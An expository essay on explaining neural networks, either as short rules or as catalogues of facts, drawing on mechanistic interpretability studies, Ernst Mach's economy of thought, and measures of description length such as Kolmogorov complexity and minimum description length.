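# Short rules and catalogues of facts as explanations of neural networks

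## What there is to explain in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input numbers may represent a photograph, a sentence or the position in a board game, and the output numbers may represent a label, a next word or a move. Engineers usually choose only the function's general shape, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match a large set of examples. Image classifiers and chatbots are made this way. Their makers can read every number in them but can seldom say how those numbers produce the answers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out how.

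An explanation of a neural network can be a short rule or a catalogue of facts. A short rule is much shorter than the list of cases it covers, and a reader can use it to work out each case, including cases that are not on the list. A catalogue is a collection of separately established facts, none of which follows from the others. Taking apart a very small network helps show what either kind of explanation would have to explain.

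### A network of three units

Neural networks consist of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), then adds up the products and one more number (a bias). Many units replace a negative result with zero before passing it on. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets these parameters, which determine what the network computes for every possible input.

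Suppose a network receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of them 0 or 1, and should return the last binary digit of their sum. In binary, 1 + 1 is written 10, so the right answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Three units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

This network has nine parameters: four weights of 1 into h₁ and h₂, their biases of 0 and −1, weights of 1 and −2 from h₁ and h₂ to the output, and an output bias of 0. When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

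| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes one input. Unlike parameters, activations change from one input to the next. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Here h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so it is a feature for that property, which is the condition for carrying in binary addition. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. In this network, h₂, its incoming weights and its outgoing weight of −2 form a circuit that handles the carrying case.

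The last column of the table shows an ablation, which means switching a part off to see what changes. With h₂ held at zero, three of the four answers stay the same and the fourth changes from 0 to 2, which is direct evidence of what h₂ contributes.

The parameters also determine the network's outputs for inputs outside the table. Given the inputs 2 and 1, the network returns 3 − 4 = −1, although the last binary digit of 3 is 1. The description "it returns the last binary digit of the sum" therefore holds for the four cases in the table but not for every input.

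Training finds such numbers by making small corrections. Suppose the weight from h₂ to the output is −1.5. Given the inputs 1 and 1, the network then returns 0.5 instead of the correct 0, a squared error of 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so subtracting one tenth of the slope from the weight changes it to −1.6 and the output to 0.4. Training makes such corrections to all the parameters, over many examples.

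### Features and circuits in large networks

Larger networks contain far more of the same ingredients. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, by Anthropic, describes billions of computations for every word the company's language model Claude writes. The ingredients are also harder to recognise. In the small network one feature coincided with one unit, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that single units in real networks often respond to several kinds of thing at once. Researchers therefore look for features in patterns across many units.

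*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It uses a more readable substitute for the model, which roughly reproduces the model's activations from a sparse dictionary of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the substitute, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

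A circuit found in a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the team tested it in the original model by suppressing groups of features more strongly than switching them off would. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

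Experiments like these matter because a pattern in the activations can track a property that the network never uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts a stricter test from Jacqueline Harding's work. A pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, removing that information harms the network's performance, and planting it where the property is absent can mislead the network. The swap from Texas to California comes close to meeting the last condition. However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

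### Why full access is not enough

Anyone who has a network's parameters can list every multiplication and addition that leads from an input to an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this list the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The list takes a few lines for the three-unit network but millions of steps for an image classifier, and it doesn't show which of those steps made the difference between "cat" and "dog". Each new photograph also needs a new list.

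Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they can inspect any part of a trained network and compute anything they like about it. In that sense they have a complete description, yet they know of nobody who feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog or prefers one Go move to another.

Perhaps the only obstacle is human patience, and a reader who could take in thousands of parameters at once would see what they do. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on this. At the Alan Turing Institute in London, the team trained small networks to play three games, two of which they designed. They gave the raw parameters, about seventeen thousand numbers, to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which had no tools and could not run the networks.

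It recovered the layout of the games reliably. For the network that played Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game in all three attempts. It mostly missed how the games worked. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and mistook the action that whacks the mole for one the player avoids. In another game, it failed to identify an enemy ship as the source of the hazards. The layout was easy to recover because each parameter in the first layer belongs to a known square of the board, and a simple heatmap shows a human much the same picture.

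The same team also found a network that could be explained from its parameters alone. Astra had written it, number by number, to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differ from zero. Two language models received these weights and the rules of the game but were not allowed to run the network, and each turned it back into a short computer program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In the network, two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

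That network was easy to read because it began as a program. A Breakout network that had learned by trial and error used nearly all its weights, most of which were small. Goworek and colleagues did this work in three days with few runs per task, so the exact scores are not very reliable. Astra's failure with the trained networks doesn't prove that they contain no short program, but it is evidence against the idea that access to a network is enough to understand it, even for a reader that can process a great many numbers.

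### Three questions about one network

"Why does the network do that?" can mean at least three things. It can mean why the network gave one particular output. In the three-unit network, the answer for the inputs 1 and 1 is that h₂ became active and cancelled the 2 coming from h₁. It can also mean how the network produces a whole class of outputs, such as all its sums or all its state capitals. Or it can mean why training produced this network and not another, which depends on the examples, the general shape of the network and the method of correction.

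Sharkey and colleagues connect the question about a single output with methods that trace a decision back to the input that prompted it. They connect the question about a class of outputs with mechanistic interpretability, which rests on the hypothesis that a network handles new inputs by reusing the same computation across many inputs. Lillicrap and Kording recommend the question about training, arguing that people already understand the short program that trains a network far better than they understand the trained network.

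Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin accounts for one output. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it, and showing that the model finds every state capital by the same steps would take further experiments. The main question here is how a network produces a whole class of outputs, because that is the question to which a short rule and a catalogue offer rival kinds of answer.

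### An adding network under two standards

A lookup table can describe a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by listing the network's output for each pair of inputs. The table has 10,000 rows, one for each pair. It records the outputs exactly, including any mistakes, but it has no row for 100 + 7 and doesn't show what happens between input and output.

A catalogue covers that middle part by recording what the units and features respond to and how they affect the answer. For example, an online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that some kinds of layer mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others mainly work out properties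 such as whether it is even or odd. Entries like these can combine. For 36 + 59, a rough size in the nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. But each entry rests on its own experiment, and the feature for 6 and 9 does not show what the network does with 7 and 8.

The third description is a rule, such as the one children learn at school for adding two numbers. They add the digits column by column from the right, write down the last digit of each result, and carry 1 whenever a column reaches 10. The rule takes a few lines to write and gives the answer for numbers of any length.

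The school rule is only a guess about how the network adds, though, since a network can reach correct sums another way. Language models write their answers from left to right, so they have to choose the first digit before they write the rest. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), they do this by looking ahead one digit. For 147 + 291, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 13, so the answer must begin with 4. The method can fail for 147 + 255, because the tens add up to 9 and whether they carry depends on the units, which the method doesn't check. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so a network that works this way will be right most of the time and wrong in a predictable group of cases. One-digit lookahead is also a short rule, and it accounts for the errors as well as the correct answers.

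A network may also follow no single rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites findings that language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate heuristics, and reports that a model's accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits even after its internal representation of numbers had improved. By contrast, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately and reverse-engineered the algorithm it had learned. They then copied its parameters into a larger network, which used the same circuits for both addition and subtraction.

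An explanation of the adding network meets the standard of the short rule when a few lines let a reader derive every output the network gives, errors included. The physicist Ernst Mach asked the same of natural laws, and *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (2017) quotes him on how one formula for refraction replaces "numberless cases". An explanation meets the standard of the catalogue when its entries cover what the parts of the network do and each has passed its own test, for instance by ablation, even if no entry helps to predict the next. One explanation can contain both a rule and a catalogue. For example, the school rule for addition relies on the hundred sums of two single digits, which most children learn by heart.

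## Mach's account of natural laws as shortened descriptions

Ernst Mach (1838–1916) was an Austrian physicist and historian of physics, after whom the Mach number is named. Gori and Guzzardi, in *Ernst Mach*, trace his theory of knowledge to his experimental research. The theory's central idea, the economy of thought, is that scientists use concepts and laws to represent as many facts as possible with as little mental work as possible.

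Mach set out the view in an address to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna in May 1882, and again in his 1883 critical history, *The Science of Mechanics*. The address appears in English in his *Popular Scientific Lectures*. He recalls in an appendix to a later edition of the history that he had outlined the idea in a lecture in 1871. The physicist Gustav Kirchhoff astonished his colleagues in 1874 with a similar theory of mechanics as description, and Kirchhoff's reputation made Mach's book less surprising when it came out.

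### Why scientists shorten descriptions

Mach traces the beginnings of science to the manual arts, where people who had discovered something useful had to explain it to others. They had to pick out what was essential, and a pupil who understood them did not have to repeat their trials. Scientists likewise describe facts so that other people can reproduce them in thought without going through the experience themselves. Long descriptions take labour to give and to learn, so scientists look for shorter ones. Mach writes that these shortened descriptions are "really all that natural laws are."

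Mach's last step is to claim that laws only shorten descriptions. Laws may do other things as well, and he offers no separate proof that they don't. He relies on examples in which he expects his audience to find nothing in the law beyond the cases it replaces.

Mach thought people need economy because their minds are limited. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Ernst Mach* includes his 1872 remark that no science would have arisen if every individual fact had been directly accessible. In his 1882 lecture, he similarly said that direct counting could solve every mathematical problem, but that some counts would take a lifetime where a good method takes minutes. Someone with unlimited patience could therefore reach every result of a rule without using it.

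### A formula in place of a table of falls

Mach's first example is a falling body. Suppose that someone drops a stone and that air resistance is too small to matter. Its speed grows by 9.81 metres per second in every second, so after *t* seconds the speed is 9.81*t*. Because the speed grows steadily from zero, the average speed over the fall is half the final speed. Multiplying that average by the time gives the distance:

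distance = ½ × 9.81*t* × *t* = 4.905*t*²

A table of falls might begin like this:

| Time (seconds) | Speed (metres per second) | Distance fallen (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 44.1 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 78.5 |

The table has no row for 2.5 seconds. A reader who takes the midpoint between the distances for 2 and 3 seconds gets 31.9 metres, but the formula gives 30.7. Adding rows would reduce such errors, but a table with a row for every hundredth of a second would need a thousand rows to cover ten seconds. Mach calls the formula "a complete substitute" for the table because anyone who knows it can work out any row without remembering the others.

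The formula is short only for a reader who already knows a good deal. Mach explains that the figure 9.81 is the speed, in metres per second, that a falling body gains while the Earth completes another 86,400th of its rotation. He describes physical principles in general as concise directions that often involve further directions. Comparing the lengths of two rules therefore requires deciding what the reader already knows, which is why later measures of description length begin by fixing a language.

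### The sine law of refraction

Light bends when it passes from air into water. Physicists measure its direction by the angle between the ray and a line at right angles to the surface. The sine law relates the two angles:

sin(angle in air) = *n* × sin(angle in water)

The sine of an angle rises from 0 at 0 degrees to 1 at 90 degrees, quickly at first and then more slowly. The number *n* is the index of refraction, which is about 1.33 for light entering water from air.

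For a ray that arrives at 30 degrees, the sine is 0.5. Dividing by 1.33 gives 0.376, so the angle in the water is 22.1 degrees. For a ray at 60 degrees, the sine is 0.866, dividing gives 0.651, and the angle in the water is 40.6 degrees. The ratio of the sines is the same for both rays. If the ratio of the angles were also the same, the second angle in the water would be 44.2 degrees.

Suppose nobody has measured a ray at 47 degrees. The sine of 47 degrees is 0.731, and dividing by 1.33 gives 0.550, so the angle in the water should be 33.4 degrees. The same steps work for 47.1 degrees or any other angle, so one line of algebra and one number replace a table that could never be complete.

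The law also covers light travelling up out of the water. A ray that reaches the surface from below at 50 degrees would need an angle in air whose sine is 1.33 × 0.766, or 1.02. No angle has a sine above 1, so no ray can emerge. In a real pool, the surface does reflect all the light back down beyond about 48.8 degrees. A person who had only measured light entering water could work out this limit before seeing it.

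Despite such successes, Mach writes in *The Science of Mechanics* (in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History) that nature contains no law of refraction, "only different cases of refraction", and that people devised the law to reconstruct them.

### What a shortened description has to do

Mach's examples imply several conditions on a shortened description, though he doesn't list them. The description has to be short enough to save labour. It also has to let people work out individual cases. "Light bends towards the perpendicular when it enters water" is true and shorter than the sine law, but nobody can calculate an angle of refraction of 22.1 degrees from it. Both of Mach's rules also cover a continuous range of cases and keep only the aspect of the facts that matters to the people who use them.

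Angles vary continuously, so a finite number of measurements can't settle what happens between them. Someone who has measured refraction at every tenth degree could add to the sine law a wave that is zero at every measured angle. The altered rule would fit all the measurements but predict a different refraction at 47 degrees. Economy is a reason to prefer the sine law, since the altered rule is longer and fits the data no better, but economy doesn't guarantee that the next measurement will agree with the sine law.

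Patton (2019), in *New Water in Old Buckets*, shows that Mach accepted this risk. She quotes his statement that science must "hasten beyond" experience while constantly expecting either confirmation or its opposite. Mach compares this to watching a moving body disappear behind a pillar. People assume that it keeps moving and are not surprised when it comes out on the other side. Patton distinguishes this kind of gap-filling, which uses ideas that experience suggests, from inventing things that no experience could reach, such as Newton's absolute space. She adds that the distinction is her own inference from Mach's account. Inferring an angle of refraction that nobody has measured counts as gap-filling.

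A rule also has to come with a statement of the cases it covers. The short description of the three-unit network, for example, held only for inputs of 0 and 1.

Mach says that a law always contains less than the fact, since it keeps only an aspect of it. The sine law gives the direction of a ray in water but not how much of the light the surface reflects. The formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, so it gives a speed of 98 metres per second after ten seconds, whereas a skydiver falling flat levels off at about 55. Mach says such omissions are sometimes deliberate and sometimes unavoidable, and that scientists never represent facts more precisely than they need to at the time. Whether an omission is a fault then depends on the purpose. Ignoring air resistance makes the formula useless for planning a parachute jump, though it is still good enough for a stone dropped from a balcony.

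### When a field of facts counts as explained

Besides single laws, which each cover one kind of case, Mach describes how people come to understand a whole field, or "province", of facts. At first they see only disconnected and apparently contradictory facts. Gradually they discover a few simple elements from which they can mentally construct all the others. Once they find the same elements everywhere, they no longer feel lost, and the province "is explained for us".

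Mach illustrates this with the history of optics. Physicists who have learned that light travels in straight lines encounter refraction, where it bends. The index of refraction accounts for the bending, but each colour turns out to need its own index. Physicists also get used to light becoming brighter when more light is added, and then find a case where adding light produces darkness. In the end they recognise one fact in all these phenomena: light is periodic, like a wave, and its speed depends on its period and on the material it passes through. Two waves can cancel each other where the crests of one meet the troughs of the other, so it is no longer a contradiction that adding light can produce darkness.

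In an earlier lecture in the same collection, from 1868, Mach describes how the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau dipped wire frames into soapy water and studied the films that formed. Plateau found that flat films always meet in threes, and that the edges where they meet come together in fours, in each case at nearly equal angles. These two rules describe soap films but not thicker bodies of liquid. Both follow from the wider principle that a liquid takes the shape with the smallest surface area the circumstances allow. This principle also explains why a free drop of oil is round. Mach remarks that a person who understands the reason for a law, and not only its wording, can handle cases that the wording does not fit.

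In 1868 Mach was willing to ask for the reason behind a rule, and he traced a liquid's tendency to form the smallest surface to the attraction between its particles. In his more guarded lecture of 1882, he says that the question "why?" is appropriate when something seems contradictory, but that people can go on asking it after nothing remains to be understood. He denies that there has ever been any understanding other than "a mental mastery of facts". The two lectures can be reconciled if the reason for a law is simply a wider law from which more cases follow. Many later philosophers have wanted understanding to involve more than this.

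Mach's description of explanation combines the ability to work out cases with the feeling of no longer being lost. Someone who assumes that doubling the angle in air doubles the angle in water may stop feeling lost but will still get cases wrong. The ability to work out cases and check them is the better test, and it is the one Mach uses in his examples of falling bodies and refraction.

### The list that the sine law needs

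The law of refraction is Mach's model of a short rule, yet nobody can use it without looking something up. The sine law does not contain the number 1.33. Someone had to measure it for water, and other substances have other indices. These are approximate values for light entering from air, with the angles that follow from them:

| Substance | Measured index | Angle inside for a ray at 30° | Angle inside for a ray at 60° |
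|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.33 | 22.1° | 40.6° |
| Ethanol | 1.36 | 21.6° | 39.6° |
| Crown glass | 1.52 | 19.2° | 34.7° |
| Diamond | 2.42 | 11.9° | 21.0° |

The two columns of angles follow from the rule and the column of indices. The rule does not give the indices, and knowing those for water and glass does not help in working out the one for diamond, so the column of indices is a catalogue. Mach acknowledges this, saying that the written record of natural constants greatly helps to relieve the memory, and he mentions the separate index for each colour. In water, red light has an index of about 1.331 and violet light about 1.343, so a ray of white light arriving at 60 degrees spreads out between roughly 40.6 and 40.2 degrees.

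A lookup table for a hundred substances and ninety angles would need 9,000 entries, while the rule needs only a hundred refractive indices. The rule also shortens the catalogue of indices. Light can pass between any two of the hundred substances, which makes 4,950 pairs, but nobody has to measure an index for each pair because it is the ratio of the two substances' own indices. For light passing from water into crown glass, it is 1.52 divided by 1.33, or about 1.14. Each new substance still adds an entry to the catalogue, because the rule doesn't supply its index.

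A deeper theory can change which facts we have to list. The refractive index of a substance is the ratio between the speed of light outside it and the speed inside it. This gives the index a physical meaning, but physicists then need a list of speeds. They can now calculate some indices from the structure of the material, but this requires facts about its atoms. Sometimes a deeper theory makes the description much more economical. Gori and Guzzardi mention that Mach saw Newton's law of gravitation as an economical replacement for Kepler's three laws of planetary motion. But to calculate a planet's path from Newton's law, physicists still need a starting position and velocity.

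Mach's examples from mathematics also include lists. People who multiply large numbers rely on a multiplication table they have learned by heart, and in his day they looked up logarithms in printed tables. He counts both as economy of thought because they replace new calculations with old results. A stored answer therefore saves more work than a rule when people need it often and would take a long time to derive it.

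Another of Mach's examples combines a short rule with a correction of what the rule gets wrong. People describe a certain solid as a cube with trimmed corners, although such a solid is not a cube. According to Mach, they find it more economical to correct a familiar idea than to form a new one, and he thinks that all judgement works this way.

Shortening the rule can also make the rest of the description longer. In 1894, a system of mechanics by Heinrich Hertz, the physicist who first produced radio waves, was published that did without forces. In his system, masses move in straight lines at constant speed unless rigid connections to other masses prevent them, and he assumed hidden masses where none were visible. *The Science of Mechanics* applies this to a mass *m* that moves at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r*. Physicists usually say that a force of *mv*²/*r* pulls the mass towards the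 centre. On Hertz's approach, they could instead imagine that a rigid link of length 2*r* connects it to an equal mass on the opposite side of the circle. *The Science of Mechanics* praises the system as simpler and more beautiful in principle but judges the old one better in practice, because working out the hidden masses case by case would lead to far-fetched inventions.

Mach claims that even the grandest principles of physics are descriptions, no different in kind from a natural historian's records of the features of plants and animals. The sine law covers endlessly many cases in one line, while a description of a beetle covers the beetles of one species, so the two differ in how much description they save. People who cite Mach in support of short rules can fairly say that he ranked them highest, but they cannot cite him for the view that a catalogue explains nothing.

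### The geometer's curve

The lecture does contain one image in which a rule makes a list of parts unnecessary. Mach describes a geometer who first divides a curve into small straight segments to understand it. The geometer knows the segments are provisional and arbitrary, and stops thinking about them after finding the law of the curve.

The falling stone shows what Mach means. The distance it has fallen, plotted against time, forms a curve that grows steeper. Straight segments one second long follow the curve fairly well, but they are off by 1.23 metres at their midpoints. Segments of half a second are off by 0.31 metres, and segments of a tenth of a second by just over a centimetre. Halving the segment length cuts the largest error to a quarter but doubles the number of segments to list. The formula 4.905*t*² has no segments and no such error. The person drawing the segments chooses where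 each one ends, and those points don't correspond to any change in the stone.

The comparison holds only for curves that have a short law. A geometer who divides the coast of Norway into straight segments will not find one line of algebra to replace them, and the list of segments may be the best description anyone can give. Being able to divide something into parts does not show whether it has a short law.

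Mach regarded atoms and molecules as tools that physicists had made for themselves, like the segments into which a geometer divides a curve, and warned against treating them as realities behind the phenomena. He expected physics to give up its "mosaic play with stones" in time, but he was wrong, and physics kept atoms. Parts that researchers introduce for convenience can turn out to be either mere aids to description or what the thing is made of.

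### Planck's and Husserl's objections

The physicist Max Planck attacked Mach in *Die Einheit des physikalischen Weltbildes* ("The Unity of the Physical World-Picture", 1909). Planck held that physics was moving towards a single picture of the world that would be the same for every observer and would no longer depend on the human senses. He did not see how a principle about saving human effort could account for such a picture. He also argued that Copernicus, Kepler and Newton held out against tradition and authority because they believed their pictures of the world were real, not because they found them economical.

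The appeal to history is the weaker part. Mach could reply that he was describing what a law amounts to, not what inspired its discoverer. Even if belief in a real cosmic order kept Kepler at his calculations, his laws would still be short descriptions of how the planets move. Mach could also explain why different observers arrive at the same picture. He names a relatively stable environment as the condition of all science, and people who shorten descriptions of the same stable facts should often get similar results.

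Mach's account has more difficulty with atoms. From 1908 Jean Perrin, a physicist in Paris, used the movements of tiny particles suspended in liquid to estimate how many molecules a standard quantity of a substance contains. His figure agreed with estimates from quite different phenomena. If atoms were only a device for shortening descriptions, there would be no obvious reason for these unrelated measurements to agree. Mach has a partial defence. According to Gori and Guzzardi, he considered atoms superfluous for as long as physical descriptions could do without them, so by his own principle physicists should accept them once the descriptions need them. This defence allows Mach to accept atoms, but it does not explain why the measurements agree.

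The question of why nature allows short descriptions at all underlies Planck's criticism. Gori and Guzzardi quote an 1894 article in which Mach leaves open how far nature matches the human need for a simple picture. He did not promise that every field of facts would have a short law.

Albert Einstein, who admired Mach and learned from his critique of Newton, had a related complaint. Physics Today's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets* quotes a letter in which Einstein wrote that Mach's theory of knowledge "cannot give birth to anything living" and could only exterminate vermin. Einstein's own debt to Mach fits that description, because Mach's demand that concepts be justified helped him reject absolute space but did not supply the theory that replaced it.

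The philosopher Edmund Husserl raised a different objection in the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900). He agreed that economy of thought could help explain how people come to think as they do and why some methods are useful, but he denied that it could be the foundation of logic or of knowledge. An economical method is one that reaches correct results with less work. Calling a method economical therefore already requires a standard of correctness, so economy cannot be the source of that standard.

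If brevity were the only criterion, we would prefer the rule "the angle in water is three quarters of the angle in air" to the sine law, because it is shorter and easier to use. For a ray at 10 degrees, the rule gives 7.5 degrees, which is right to one decimal place. But at 30 degrees it gives 22.5 instead of 22.1, and at 60 degrees it gives 45 instead of 40.6.

Mach has a good answer, partly in his discussion of Hertz. Hertz required scientific concepts to be free from contradiction, to be correct about the objects, and to contain as few superfluous features as possible. *The Science of Mechanics* equates economy with the last requirement alone and treats logical consistency as a separate necessity. Mach also pairs economy with completeness in his best-known formula, that science seeks "the completest possible presentment of facts with the least possible expenditure of thought". The three-quarters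 rule does not meet the completeness requirement.

Husserl's argument has more force against a later book, *Knowledge and Error* (1905). Mach holds there, as quoted by Gori and Guzzardi, that knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources and that "only success can tell the one from the other". But judging success requires knowing what counts as success. Mach's formula also leaves the balance between completeness and effort to the reader's judgement. The three-quarters rule may be the better choice for a diver who only looks nearly straight down, but Mach gives no way to calculate how much accuracy a saving in thought is worth. Later theorists tried to calculate this by measuring both the rule and its errors in bits.

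### How realist Mach was

Planck took Mach to have reduced the physical world to sensations. Gori and Guzzardi report that this reading later became standard, partly through Karl Popper, who did not admire Mach, and the philosophers of the Vienna Circle, who did. More recent scholars have challenged it. The dispute is about what Mach called elements, which are the colours, sounds, temperatures, pressures, spaces and times that make up experience. He regarded them as neither physical nor mental in themselves. For example, the red of an apple belongs to physics when someone studies how it changes with the lighting, and to psychology when someone studies how it depends on the eye.

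Banks (2004), in *The philosophical roots of Ernst Mach's economy of thought*, argues that Mach was a realist about the elements and an anti-realist about laws. On this reading, the elements existed even where nobody observed them. Each event was unique, and people constructed the laws of space and time to cope with so many events. Other scholars emphasize the passages where Mach describes scientists as constructing facts in thought. Gori and Guzzardi take a middle position. They think that, for Mach, people make concepts to save effort while the facts limit which concepts will work, and that he did not mean to settle the question any further.

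Mach's texts support Banks fairly well on laws. In 1872 Mach wrote that a law has no more "real value" than the individual facts together and that its value is only "economical". He made the same point when he remarked that nature contains cases of refraction but no law of refraction. The evidence on elements is more mixed, because Mach also wrote that the world people can know consists of their sensations, and he rejected both the label "realist" and the label "idealist".

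A neural network that adds numbers may use the method taught in school or some other steps. If its outputs are the only facts to describe, Mach can prefer one rule that fits them over another only for being shorter. But researchers could also count activations and the results of ablations among the facts without contradicting his account. A rule would then have to be short and also reproduce what happens inside the network, including what happens when someone alters it.

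## How the length of a description is measured

Mach left his readers to judge how much accuracy to give up for a saving in thought. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found a way to quantify such judgements by treating descriptions as computer programs. A computer stores a program as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every program has a definite length. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops.

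*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A code that gives short names to common patterns can use this statistical regularity to describe the sequence in about 7,200 bits.

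A regularity can also be hard to detect. A short program can print any number of digits of pi, but Wheeler (2019) notes in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* that a standard test cannot tell those digits from random ones.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a lookup table once someone has fixed the order of the rows and written the outputs in that order. It measures only the length of the shortest program that reproduces those outputs, but a short rule in Mach's sense also has to give the right answer for unlisted cases.

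### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The sine law takes one line in a language with a built-in sine function, but in other languages the program must also include code to calculate a sine.

The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print the same data differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. The proof uses an interpreter, written in language A, that runs programs written in language B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program gives an A program that prints the same data. The shortest A program is therefore longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with the languages swapped.

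An interpreter of 100,000 bits hardly matters for a table of a billion bits, but it makes the theorem useless for a table of a thousand bits. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. After seeing a table, someone could even invent a language in which the symbol "1" stands for the whole table. Comparing lengths therefore means little unless people choose the language before they see the data.

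The same caution applies to explanations in words. "This feature responds to Texas" is short because English already has a name for Texas, while describing a feature that responds to something without a name may take a paragraph.

### Why no method always finds the shortest program

A search through every program in order of length can't reliably find the shortest one that prints the data, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

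No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If a program of 100,000 bits could, a second program could go through all strings in order, use the first program to measure each one, and print the first string whose complexity is above a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The second program would need the 100,000 bits of the first and perhaps a few thousand more, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

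People can still establish that a short program exists, by finding one. They usually cannot establish that none exists.

Grünwald describes practical methods that use a restricted language, such as the language of polynomials, in which a computer can always find the shortest description. These methods are less general because they miss any regularity their language cannot express.

### Most tables have no short rule

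A simple count proves that most tables have no short description, even though nobody can calculate the complexity of every table. A network that takes ten inputs, each 0 or 1, can receive 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of inputs. If the network answers yes or no to each combination, its lookup table holds 1,024 answers and takes 1,024 bits. Since each answer can be either yes or no, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables.

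A description that saves more than 10 bits can have at most 1,013 bits. There is one description of no bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰¹³ = 2¹⁰¹⁴ − 1

Each description can stand for only one table, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 tables (2¹⁰¹⁴ / 2¹⁰²⁴) can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The proof works for any language, as long as it is the same for all the tables.

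Short rules fit very few tables even when they are allowed some mistakes. Suppose a rule may get up to 102 of the 1,024 answers wrong, about a tenth. There are fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ ways to choose the wrong rows, so each rule fits fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ tables this closely. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ rules of 500 bits or less, so together they fit fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ tables, which is less than one in eight trillion of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables.

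The count covers all possible tables, most of which look random. But training adjusts a network to examples that often contain regularities, so the tables that networks end up with may well belong to the tiny share with short rules. The proof only means that a short rule is not guaranteed.

### A rule with a list of exceptions

Many tables follow a rule most of the time. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen began to develop the minimum description length principle, which deals with such cases by charging for the rule and for whatever the rule leaves out. In its simplest form, the principle selects the rule that makes this sum as small as possible:

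total length = L(rule) + L(data given the rule)

A two-part description states a rule and then gives the extra information a reader needs to recover the data. L(rule) is the number of bits in the first part, and L(data given the rule) is the number of bits in the second.

Suppose three rules of different lengths fit a table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers with different numbers of exceptions. Stating the number of exceptions takes 10 bits. Each exception takes another 10 bits for its row number, but the correct answer needs no extra bits because it is the opposite of what the rule gives.

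| Description | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | none | none | none | 1,024 |
| Rough rule | 60 | 20 | 210 | 270 |
| Better rule | 150 | 5 | 60 | 210 |
| Perfect rule | 260 | 0 | 10 | 270 |

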